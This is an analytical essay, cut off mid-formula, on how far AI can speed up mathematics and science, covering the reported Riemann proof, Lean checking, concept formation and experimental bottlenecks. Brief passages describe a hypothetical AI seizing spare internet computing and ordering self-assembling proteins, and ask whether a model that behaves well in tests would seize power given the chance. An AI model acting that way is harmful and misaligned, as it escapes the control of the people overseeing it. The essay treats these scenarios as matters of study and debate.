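Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Thirty-five days before the announcement, Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, said that the problem needed something beyond current AI and suggested 2050. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI. One surprise doesn't show that 10% was wrong, since events given a 10% chance should happen about one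 time in ten. But users of the forecasting site Metaculus moved their expected date earlier far too slowly. As recently as July they expected a proof in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they still expected it in 2035.

Mowshowitz points out that many Metaculus users don't keep their predictions up to date, so the true expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. AI was no better than people at predicting the proof. When asked, Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day period at 0.05%. Matt Schwartz won $200 by betting at even odds in December 2024 that a proof would come by the end of 2026.

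Within a week of the proof, the odds on betting markets that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the change an overreaction. One solved problem is weak evidence about how long a different one will take. The forecasters who were wrong about Riemann probably relied too much on how long people had been stuck, as did believers in the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

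### Unreliable search and strict checking

Even rare mistakes add up over a long chain of reasoning, so no one could trust a proof of 17 million lines without a mechanical check. If there were one fatal mistake per million lines on average, the chance that the whole proof was right would be about one in 24 million. The sign error in October was the kind that Lean catches, but without that check it got into three published manuscripts. So AI can make discoveries quickly in mathematics even though it makes mistakes, as long as something else catches them.

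AI has also made checking proofs faster. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Experts needed months to verify Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof, and in 2024 Buzzard started a multi-year project to write a proof in Lean. Anthropic reports that Claude finished a Lean proof in 11 days, working largely on its own.

People still have to compare what Lean has checked with what somebody says was proved. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If they are right, the theorem is still proved, but Lean hasn't checked the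 argument in the paper.

Another dispute is whether a theorem answers the original question. On October 26, along with the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics, is mathematically well defined. This is part of another Millennium problem. In November, five physicists whom OpenAI had asked to assess the proof released its Lean code and affirmed the result. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem description excludes this kind of existence proof unless further properties of the theory are also established, which OpenAI has not done. No proof checker can settle this objection, because it concerns what the prize requires.

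For some precisely stated problems, AI can now go from a question to a checked answer in days or weeks, even where people had been stuck for a century. In September OpenAI's agents started on all the open Millennium problems and solved one, though the company moved agents away from the others before they had long to try. Understanding the answers takes much longer than finding them, and specialists are still trying to turn the Riemann proof into an explanation people can follow. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that the Clay Institute's president says it hasn't decided whether to award the prize for the proof. The institute's rules require publication followed by a wait of at least two years, so it can't award the prize before the end of 2028.

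## Can AI form new concepts or only recombine known ones?

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that it is true, but many mathematicians mainly wanted to know why. Theory building means inventing the concepts and frameworks that explain why results hold. Hindustan Times gives the example of negative numbers. Before anyone had that concept, no calculator, however fast or accurate, could have subtracted three from two.

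Mathematicians can now define negative numbers using only zero and the counting numbers. They write a − b as the pair (a, b), and treat (a, b) and (c, d) as the same number if a + d = b + c. Then 2 − 3 is the pair (2, 3), which is the same as (0, 1), or −1. The definition uses only pairs and addition, so in a sense the new concept is a recombination of old ones. But people used negative numbers for more than a thousand years before anyone defined them this way, and nobody has any use for endless other rules for pairing numbers. Even if AI only recombines what it has read, it could produce new concepts, provided it can tell which combinations are worth keeping.

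### Philosophers on discovery

In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which they show that it is right. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accepted the ring because it explained how many different compounds they could make by replacing benzene's hydrogen atoms. Reichenbach thought logic applied only to justification, which is also the only part Lean handles.

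The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought discovery had a logic, which he called abduction. We observe a surprising fact. If some hypothesis were true, the fact would be unsurprising, so we have a reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. For example, if the street is wet in the morning, it may have rained overnight. In 1958 Harry Frankfurt pointed out a gap in this account. The reasoner must already have thought of the hypothesis to see that it would explain the fact. Peirce's pattern therefore explains why a hypothesis deserves a test, but not where it came from.

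Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that scientists spend most of their time solving puzzles within a shared framework, or paradigm, and only occasionally replace it. A new paradigm can change what the old words mean. Heating a sealed pot doesn't change its mass in Newton's physics, but in Einstein's it adds a tiny amount, because energy has mass. A scientist who only worked out the consequences of Newton's concepts would never reach that conclusion.

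Margaret Boden, who studied creativity in people and computers, divided it into three kinds. The first combines familiar things, as when a composer puts a folk tune in a symphony. The second explores what existing rules allow, as when a composer writes a new fugue. The third transforms the rules themselves, as Arnold Schoenberg did when he gave up writing music in a key. The dispute is mostly about whether AI can do the third. It has clearly managed the first. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture as combining techniques from two fields of mathematics.

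### What mathematicians see in the Riemann proof

According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Terence Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure that proving it would require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. If they were right, the proof must contain one or the other, but only a new type of mathematics would clearly be theory building.

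OpenAI's October 6 result was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the full Riemann hypothesis because it only keeps the zeros a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that the proof uses many things people had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. At first glance, he thought the proof of the full hypothesis used "completely different ingredients". This may mean only that the ingredients differ from OpenAI's, not that they are new to mathematics.

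His Oxford colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of the proof was theory building and how much used existing techniques. Kevin Buzzard, who helped to verify it, said mathematicians know the proof is correct but don't know what the proof is. All three spoke within days of its release, and it will take a long time to read. Claude also described the proof in ordinary language, but the description was more than a quarter of a million pages long, and Levent Alpöge decided it was too unreadable to post.

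Even a new concept in the proof might not be Claude's, since Alpöge chose the approach. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Claude supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. In a news report that Off the Kuff reproduces, Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof that he didn't fully understand.

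The mathematician Eugenia Cheng doesn't count the proof as mathematics at all. According to The Week, she compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. The comparison is fair if the point of mathematics is the process of finding a proof. But people can study a machine's proof afterwards and sometimes learn from it. Shalyt and colleagues mention a counterexample that Anthropic's Fable model found to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial equations can be reversed. The construction was opaque at first but was later reverse-engineered, explained in geometric terms and generalised.

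### The argument that language models can't jump

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models can't start a scientific revolution. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* summarises his paper. Zahavy accepts that models can deduce consequences, find patterns in data and choose among known explanations, as a doctor does when making a diagnosis. He thinks a model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but he doubts it could come up with those assumptions.

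His reason is that AI models learn from the gap between what they predict and what happens, and Einstein had almost no such gap. The exception was a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet. Einstein started instead by imagining how a falling person would feel. Zahavy concludes that such a leap requires a simulated body and physical world, not just language.

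But Einstein also had to resolve a conflict between two theories. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity, Einstein's own theory of 1905, doesn't allow any influence to travel faster than light. A reasoner could notice this conflict from the theories alone, without measurements. Shalyt and colleagues propose building AI systems that use such conflicts. The systems would suggest temporary axioms, work out what they imply, and revise them whenever the results contradicted the data or one another. Lean, by contrast, shows whether a conclusion follows from fixed axioms, but it can't show that the axioms need replacing.

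*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) makes an argument like Zahavy's about Max Planck and the light inside a hot oven. Classical physics gives every possible vibration of the light the same average energy, kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. There is no limit to how high the frequency can go, so the total energy comes out infinite. Planck assumed instead that a vibration of frequency ν can only gain or lose energy in packets of size hν, where h is another constant. Its average energy is then

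hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1).

For example, if a packet is ten times kT, the average energy is about 0.00045 kT, because there is rarely enough energy for even one packet. High frequencies therefore contribute almost nothing, and the total is finite.

Nothing in classical physics suggested these packets, so they are a good example of a new concept. They are a weaker example of a leap without data. In October 1900 Planck found a formula that fitted new measurements, and he introduced the packets two months later to derive it. AI systems are already good at fitting formulas to data. Physicists, including Planck, took much longer to accept that the packets were more than a mathematical device.

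Shalyt and colleagues see no fundamental limit on AI creativity. They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks, such as calculus. In July 2026 they wrote that AI had produced many new solutions and laws but no new principles or frameworks. In their view, new ideas are easy to produce, and the hard part is judging which one is worth years of work. Good physicists rely on a "gut feeling" that they rarely write down, so a model has little to learn it from. Training also pulls models towards what most experts believe. Einstein, by contrast, spent about a decade on relativity.

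Physicists have since used AI for more ambitious work. On November 25, 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal for a theory of quantum gravity in empty space, written with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the theory appears to give finite answers where earlier calculations gave infinite ones. It also reports that the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems caused by the AI. Physicists have no equivalent of Lean that could settle such a dispute quickly.

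### Hiding the answer from the model

Today's models have read about relativity and quantum theory, so "rediscovering" either is weak evidence that a model can form new concepts. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test in which a model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two explanations reinterpreted the evidence. In one case the choice was between Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory, which kept the aether, the supposed medium for light. Over five cases, the model was right 87% of the time when it saw the real names and 48% when it saw arbitrary labels, about the same as guessing. Relativity was the exception, at 100% either way, because its formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. Memory may not explain the whole gap, because two of the cases were invented and the model still got 83% of those right when it saw the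 names. The names probably contained hints.

Stronger models may depend less on memory. In one setting of *SciGame* (2026), a set of discovery games, GPT-6 Astra solved over 95% of episodes at the first step, whether the episodes used real laws or altered ones. But finding an altered law doesn't require inventing a concept if the law can be written with familiar quantities.

A cleaner test would use a model trained only on texts from before the discovery. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed one in early 2026, according to *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026). His test would give an AI everything people knew before 1911 and check whether it produces general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This is somewhat easier than it sounds, because by 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity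 can't be told apart from acceleration within a small region, and mathematicians had already worked out the geometry of curved spaces. The model would still have to connect these ideas.

Several groups have built models from old texts, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists some of them with their cutoff years. One of the larger ones, described in *Introducing talkie*, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Meta trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on up to 9 trillion tokens, about 35 times as many. Willison notes that talkie's developers are interested in Hassabis's question, but this version can't be used to test it, since writers in the 1920s discussed relativity at length. A model with a 1911 cutoff would have even less training text, so if it failed, we wouldn't know whether the cause was a lack of imagination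 or a lack of text.

A smaller experiment had this problem. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model that had only read Earth-centred astronomy could infer that the Earth moves. The model occasionally wrote a sentence suggesting that it does, but couldn't sustain an explanation over several sentences. With 110 million parameters and about 30 million tokens of training text, it could hardly have sustained an explanation on any topic.

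Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, chose a much simpler concept, zero. They trained models on 10,000 sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, in which the symbol 0 appeared only as the last digit of answers like 10, and tested them on sums such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0. None of the models, including two with a billion parameters, could do them. But when 64 of the training sums involved zero, a model the size of GPT-2 that had first learned English got more than 60% right. A model that had not learned English needed about twice as many examples to do as well.

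Zeng and colleagues also left out each of the other digits in turn. The models did best when the missing digit was in the middle and worst when it was 0 or 9, which suggests that they were filling gaps between numbers they knew rather than extending the number system. The test isn't entirely fair, though. A person could work out that 3 − 3 needs an answer, but nothing in the training sums shows what adding 0 should do. The models were also tiny by current standards and had to answer without writing out their working. The experiment is stronger evidence that a few examples of a new concept help enormously than that AI can't invent one.

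### New links in a bounded space

Giving a model more time to recombine concepts may not lead it to new ones. In *Graph-Native Reinforcement Learning Enables Traceable Scientific Hypothesis Generation through Conceptual Recombination*, Pal, Sourav and colleagues (2026) built a system that draws a network of concepts before proposing a hypothesis in materials science. They measured novelty by turning the system's text into points in a space where similar meanings lie close together. Its ideas were two to three times as diverse as those of ordinary models. But with more computing time to extend the network, it mostly made more links between distant concepts within the same bounded region of that space.

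Markus Buehler, one of the researchers, had reported a seemingly opposite result in *Agentic Deep Graph Reasoning Yields Self-Organizing Knowledge Networks* (2025), where a similar system kept adding concepts and links without levelling off. Both results can be true, because 1,000 concepts allow 499,500 different pairs, so a system can make new links for a very long time without leaving the region. The measure may also miss real novelty. "Curved space" was a radical idea made of two ordinary words, and a method that measures how similar a text is to existing ones might have placed it close to familiar ideas.

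*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) approaches the question mathematically, starting from a 2024 proof by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala that well-calibrated language models must sometimes state falsehoods. If a discovery is a true statement that was absent from the training data, then under their assumptions a model would almost never make one, because plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber unseen truths. The paper therefore adds a "frontier" of conjectures that are true more often, and proves a limit on the ratio of discoveries to false guesses among them. If one in ten frontier conjectures is true and the model can't distinguish it from the rest, the model will make nine false guesses for every discovery.

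That ratio would be unacceptable if people simply believed the model's guesses, but in mathematics Lean can reject the nine wrong ones. The proof also has little bearing on new concepts, because it assumes a fixed set of possible statements. Before people had negative numbers, nobody could have stated that "two minus three is minus one", so it would have been missing from that set rather than an unlikely member of it.

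### Fields without a checker

Even in mathematics, Lean can't tell an important theorem from a dull one. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* argues that this kind of judgement will become scarcer than proofs. John Sous, a physicist at Yale, makes a similar distinction in The News' *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* He expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard, but calls building a model of something confusing a "very artistic" process. When he and others reviewed 250 of AI models' physics answers that graders had marked wrong, they found a genuine physics error in only 12.

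Philosophy consists largely of poorly defined problems, and so does part of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In a 2025 essay, *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates empirical alignment work from conceptual work. An experiment can show whether a new training method makes a model lie less. But nobody can safely run an experiment to see whether a model that behaves well in tests would still do so if it had the chance to seize power, so that question is partly conceptual. Carlsmith thinks conceptual work is harder to automate because people have to judge it by argument, and they often disagree about which arguments are good. He also thinks that automating the empirical work first could help with the conceptual work.

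Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about these problems for many years, is more worried. He argues that people make progress in philosophy without understanding how, so they can't program the skill into an AI. They would also have trouble telling whether an AI had learned it or had only learned to write what philosophers approve of. An AI that was brilliant at science but poor at philosophy might help people act quickly on mistaken ideas about what is valuable.

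One reply is that AI can learn to judge arguments as it learns any other skill, even from people who are often wrong. If 101 judges each independently pick the better of two arguments 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. A model trained on many such judgements could become a better judge than any of the people who made them. But if most of the judges share a prejudice, the model will learn that too.

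AI systems could also help the judges. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the judges hadn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. This is encouraging, but the researchers could measure this only because the story contained the answers.

Philosophy has a few answers of this kind as well. Many philosophers once accepted that knowledge is justified true belief, but most of them changed their minds after Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. In a simpler example, someone reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right. Their belief is true and they have a good reason for it, but they don't know the time. We could ask a model trained on texts from before 1931 what is wrong with the old definition, and almost any philosopher could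 mark its answer. If we asked the model whether it is conscious, nobody could mark its answer this way, because philosophers still don't agree on what would settle the question.

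## What limits discovery that depends on experiments?

Biologists could check a model's answer about why cells age only after waiting for the results of experiments. Kevin Kelly, who doubts that "smarter than humans" means anything, thinks this wait is why superhuman AI won't produce instant breakthroughs. In 2008 he coined the word "thinkism" for what he considers the mistaken idea that intelligence alone can solve problems.

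### The argument against thinkism

In The Technium's *Thinkism*, Kelly quotes a scenario from people who expected superintelligence to transform the world in days. A new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power, learns within hours to design proteins that fold as intended, and emails orders for them to laboratories. Two days later the proteins arrive by courier and assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced molecular-scale machines.

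Kelly predicts that "not much" will happen the day after such an AI appears. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading every published paper, because the necessary facts aren't in the papers. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles. A computer can simulate a cell quickly, but somebody has to check the simulation against a real cell, at the cell's own speed. Kelly hopes that AI will speed science up significantly, and denies only that discoveries would be instant. In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a later version, he adds that science needs imagination and perseverance, which people can supply. That point is weaker, because a machine can repeat an experiment ten thousand times without getting bored.

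Part of the scenario came true in 2020, when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratories can measure them. But it learned from more than 100,000 shapes that laboratories had measured over about fifty years. Kelly was right that the data had to come from experiments, but once there was enough data, computation replaced a great many new experiments.

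*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, argues that a superintelligence could run experiments faster, make them smaller, run many at once and choose better ones. In 2013, one machine could already test 1,536 compounds at a time, using about a two-thousandth of a drop of each. The reply also suggests that a better mind might learn from ten experiments what a lesser mind would need a thousand to learn.

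Some problems do allow a saving that large. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a certain bacterium. Testing them separately takes about a thousand tests. A researcher could instead number them from 0 to 1,023 in binary, which takes ten digits, and mix ten pools. The first pool contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second contains every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. The researcher then tests all ten pools at once and writes down, in order, 1 for each pool that kills the bacteria and 0 for each that doesn't. The result is the binary number of the right compound. No plan can guarantee success with fewer tests, since nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 512 compounds. The plan fails if two compounds work or if the mixtures interfere with each other. It also doesn't shorten the time the bacteria take to die.

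The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials to build a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783 because people had the data they needed but lacked the idea. This is a better example of how little evidence a good mind needs than the study that *Think Twice* cites, in which half of the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels. They already knew what Napoleon looked like, and nobody could have learned his face from 42 pixels.

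The reply is weakest on speed. It describes a mind that runs ten million times faster than ours, with a schedule measured in microseconds. But thinking faster doesn't make human cells divide sooner. They divide about once a day, which would feel like 27,000 years to such a mind.

### Five limits on what intelligence can do

Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, takes a position between these two in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He then asks how much being smarter helps with each task, which he calls the returns to intelligence. An air force with too few planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots, and in the same way something else will hold science up once intelligence is plentiful. Amodei lists five limits:

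- Speed of the outside world: cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Need for data: particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity: in a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately adds only about 20 days.
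- Constraints from humans: an AI that respects people has to work within laws on clinical trials, for example, and can't force anyone to change their habits.
- Physical laws: nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors before it becomes unreliable.

Amodei thinks AI will find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells. He predicts it would give us the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool, and that these discoveries drive more than half of progress in the field. He thinks more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as fast.

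One of his reasons is that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Another is that many of the discoveries could have been made much earlier. For example, biologists have known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once.

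The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because biologists spent much of those 25 years collecting data. In 1987 they had found only some strange repeated sequences in the DNA of one bacterium. In 2005 several groups noticed that the stretches between such repeats matched the DNA of viruses, but only because others had sequenced those viruses. An experiment in 2007 confirmed that CRISPR protects bacteria against viruses. A smarter mind might have shortened the 25 years, but it couldn't have made the discovery in 1987 by thought alone. When the same people make several discoveries, it may be partly because the first one brings them money and good students.

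Amodei doubts that AI could produce 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time. He is more open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. That is at least as fast on average, but the longer period leaves time for several rounds of experiments, each as large as laboratories can manage.

Some readers objected online that Amodei was too cautious, because he seems to assume AI will stay only a little smarter than the best people for the whole 5 to 10 years. They argued that if AI put far more thought into a problem than our civilisation has ever put into anything, nobody could rule out its finding a way round a limit, and that humanlike robots alone might speed up experiments tenfold. Amodei expects AI to keep improving, but he thinks the other limits will reduce the effect. His critics are right that we can't rule out a way round most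 of these limits, but we don't know how long finding one would take, and the search might itself need experiments.

Kelly wrote that nobody can speed up the slow metabolism of a cell. Biologists already know a few ways to work around this limit, and one is that they can sometimes use a faster-growing cell. Many experiments use bacteria to copy DNA, and growing a billion bacteria from one takes 30 doublings. *E. coli*, the usual choice, doubles every 20 minutes, so this takes ten hours. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, McCarty suggests a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes and would take less than five hours. Human cells would take about a month, and biologists studying how human cells behave can't replace them with bacteria.

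### How much faster would a project go?

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, 80 of thinking and 20 of experiments. If AI thinks 100 times faster, the thinking takes 0.8 weeks and the whole project takes 20.8 weeks, so it goes 4.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast thought would leave the 20 weeks of experiments, so the project could never go more than 5 times faster. If experiments had taken 80 of the 100 weeks, the project could go at most 1.25 times faster.

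This assumes that better thinking doesn't change the experiments. Suppose the 20 weeks consist of ten two-week experiments. If AI can learn as much from five well-chosen ones, the project takes 10.8 weeks and goes about 9 times faster. If none of the ten depends on another's result, a large enough laboratory can run them all at once, so the project takes 2.8 weeks and goes about 36 times faster. But if each experiment depends on the one before, extra laboratory space doesn't save any time.

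Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated a search in which intelligence affects only the choice of what to test next. When each test took 100 units of time, to represent physical research, even an agent that always chose the best test needed 902 units to finish. When each test took one unit, to represent software, the same agent needed 9.4 units.

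In a simulation, an agent that chose the best test 90% of the time, and otherwise chose at random, finished up to 8.9 times sooner than one that chose the best test 10% of the time. Luuk shows that this advantage can't exceed nine (0.9 divided by 0.1), however hard the problem is. But that limit holds only if the weaker agent still finds the best test one time in ten when there are a million bad ones. Against an agent that always chose at random, the advantage would keep growing as good tests became rarer. The simulation also fixes how long a test takes, so it can't show whether a smarter agent would invent a quicker test.

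### When thinking becomes cheap

DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, uses the term "scarcity inversion" for what happens when machines do most scientific thinking better and more cheaply than people. Hypotheses and analyses become plentiful, but four things stay scarce: good choices about what to study, access to the physical world, evidence that supports a conclusion, and institutions with the authority to act on it.

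In his example, AI agents propose 10,000 materials that might survive an extreme environment, and simulations reduce these to 40. The people in charge pick six to make, but there is only enough instrument time for two.

DeBardeleben accepts that AI can improve the analysis involved in choosing and validating. But he argues that no model can infer a measurement that nobody has made, and that only an institution can give a decision its authority and take responsibility for the outcome. He is responding to the objection that choosing and validating are also kinds of reasoning, so AI should make them easier too.

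He is right about measurements, but scarce instrument time also makes good thinking more valuable. Suppose ten of the 10,000 materials would work. Two chosen at random have about a 0.2% chance of including one of them. If simulations can select two finalists that each have a one in four chance of working, the chance that at least one works rises to about 44%, assuming they succeed or fail independently. DeBardeleben warns that the finalists might all depend on the same mistaken assumption, so he wants laboratories to reserve some time for experiments that could overturn it.

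### What automated laboratories have achieved

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) estimate that the AI of the time could roughly double the speed of biomedical research. They think future AI could make physical tasks up to 25 times faster and cognitive tasks up to 100 times faster. At those speeds, the 100-week project's 80 weeks of thinking and 20 weeks of experiments would each shrink to 0.8 weeks, making the project about 60 times faster. But if five of the 20 weeks of experiments are spent waiting for cells to grow, and nobody can shorten that wait, the project would take 6.4 weeks, which is only about 16 times faster.

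The laboratory results they collected vary just as much. One robotic system made 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120 hours, about 1.7 times as fast. A protein-engineering project took six months, including shipping delays, when such projects usually take 6 to 12 months. The researchers thought continuous operation could cut this to a week or two.

The largest speed-up, about 40 times, came from a system that ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days. A chemist would have needed about half a day for each. The system handled 16 samples at once, so it completed about 43 batches, or one every four and a half hours if it ran day and night. A single experiment therefore took about as long as it would have taken the chemist. If each experiment had depended on the last, the system would have saved little time except by working nights and weekends.

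Hebenstreit and colleagues also interviewed eight senior biomedical researchers, who doubted that AI would greatly speed up designing and running experiments but thought it might do so for writing and publishing papers. Eight people are a small sample, but one of McCarty's examples suggests why they might be right. He quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse, on a project in Rodriques's laboratory that kept failing. The laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction. A robot would have had to notice an oily film that wasn't supposed to be there to catch the problem.

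Google's Co-Scientist, a team of AI agents, produces hypotheses and leaves the experiments to people. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe how the agents propose ideas, criticise them and compare them in a tournament. The ideas scored higher the longer the agents worked, but AI did the scoring. When human experts ranked Co-Scientist against three ordinary models on 11 problems, it narrowly came first, with an average rank of 2.36. Four equally good systems would each average 2.5.

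The laboratory tests are better evidence. Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that turned out to kill leukaemia cells in a dish. It also recommended three types of drug for liver scarring, and two of them worked in laboratory tests, according to *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*. In a third test, it correctly proposed that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by using the tails of different viruses. The researchers knew this was correct only because they had already found it in experiments they hadn't yet published.

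Robin, a similar system, does a little more of the work. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), people run the experiment, and Robin then analyses the results and proposes the next one.

### Why AI-designed drugs still take years

Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The AI picked a protein to target and helped design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company took about 18 months from finding the target to choosing the molecule. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives 3 to 5 years as the usual time, while Hebenstreit and colleagues give at least 5 to 6. These estimates imply a speed-up of between two and four times.

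Trials in people followed. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that in one trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. The trial was small, and many drugs with promising early results fail later.

On September 9, 2026, Insilico Medicine announced that the first patient had received rentosertib in a Phase 3 trial, normally the last stage before approval. The company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat each for 52 weeks. The trial's leader expects approval to take three to four years under favourable conditions, at least twice as long as the company spent finding the drug.

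Garutadustat, a drug for inflammatory bowel disease, took years even to reach the larger trials. Insilico Medicine chose the molecule in January 2022, after 12 months of making and testing only about 115 compounds. It announced the first patient in a Phase 2 trial, the middle stage of clinical testing, in January 2026. If AI had designed the molecule instantly, the time from the start of design to Phase 2 would have fallen from five years to four.

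Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many patients. AI might therefore shorten trials by designing much better drugs, and regulators approved the first COVID vaccines in about nine months. But a strong effect is quick to confirm only if it appears quickly. Amodei thinks AI could double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years, and admits that we might not know by then whether it had. Researchers can look for earlier signs, such as chemical changes in the body that usually come with age. Insilico reports that rentosertib lowered patients' biological age on six such measures, but nobody knows yet whether those patients will live longer.

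## How much faster could progress become overall?

Having an AI design a drug doesn't make patients respond to it sooner. AI could still speed up overall progress if it also made better AI, which then did the next round of research. This feedback loop is the basis of the intelligence explosion hypothesis.

### The case for an intelligence explosion

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

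In 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that people can try out ideas in their heads thousands of times faster than animals can adapt through natural selection. A mind beyond ours might bring a similar increase in speed.

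Good's argument shows that improvement could continue, but not that the total improvement would be large. If the first machine designs a second that is 10% better, the second designs a third that is 5% better, and the gains keep halving, no machine in the series will be more than about 21% better than the first.

In his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky thought the dispute depended on the returns to reinvested thought, meaning how much extra thinking power a mind gets by using its thinking to improve itself. His evidence included human evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size within a few million years, although natural selection wasn't getting better at designing them, so better brains can't have become much harder to find. But people's advantage over chimpanzees also comes from knowledge passed down over thousands of generations, and evolution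 provides little evidence about how hard it is to improve a computer program. Yudkowsky didn't claim to have settled the question, and he wanted each side to write down its curve of returns so that people could test it against history.

### Ideas get harder to find

Economists have found that the returns to human research are falling. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues calculated that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity across the US economy halves roughly every 13 years. Growth has stayed fairly steady because research effort kept rising.

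Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a standard formula for this:

new ideas per year = q × R^λ × Q^φ,

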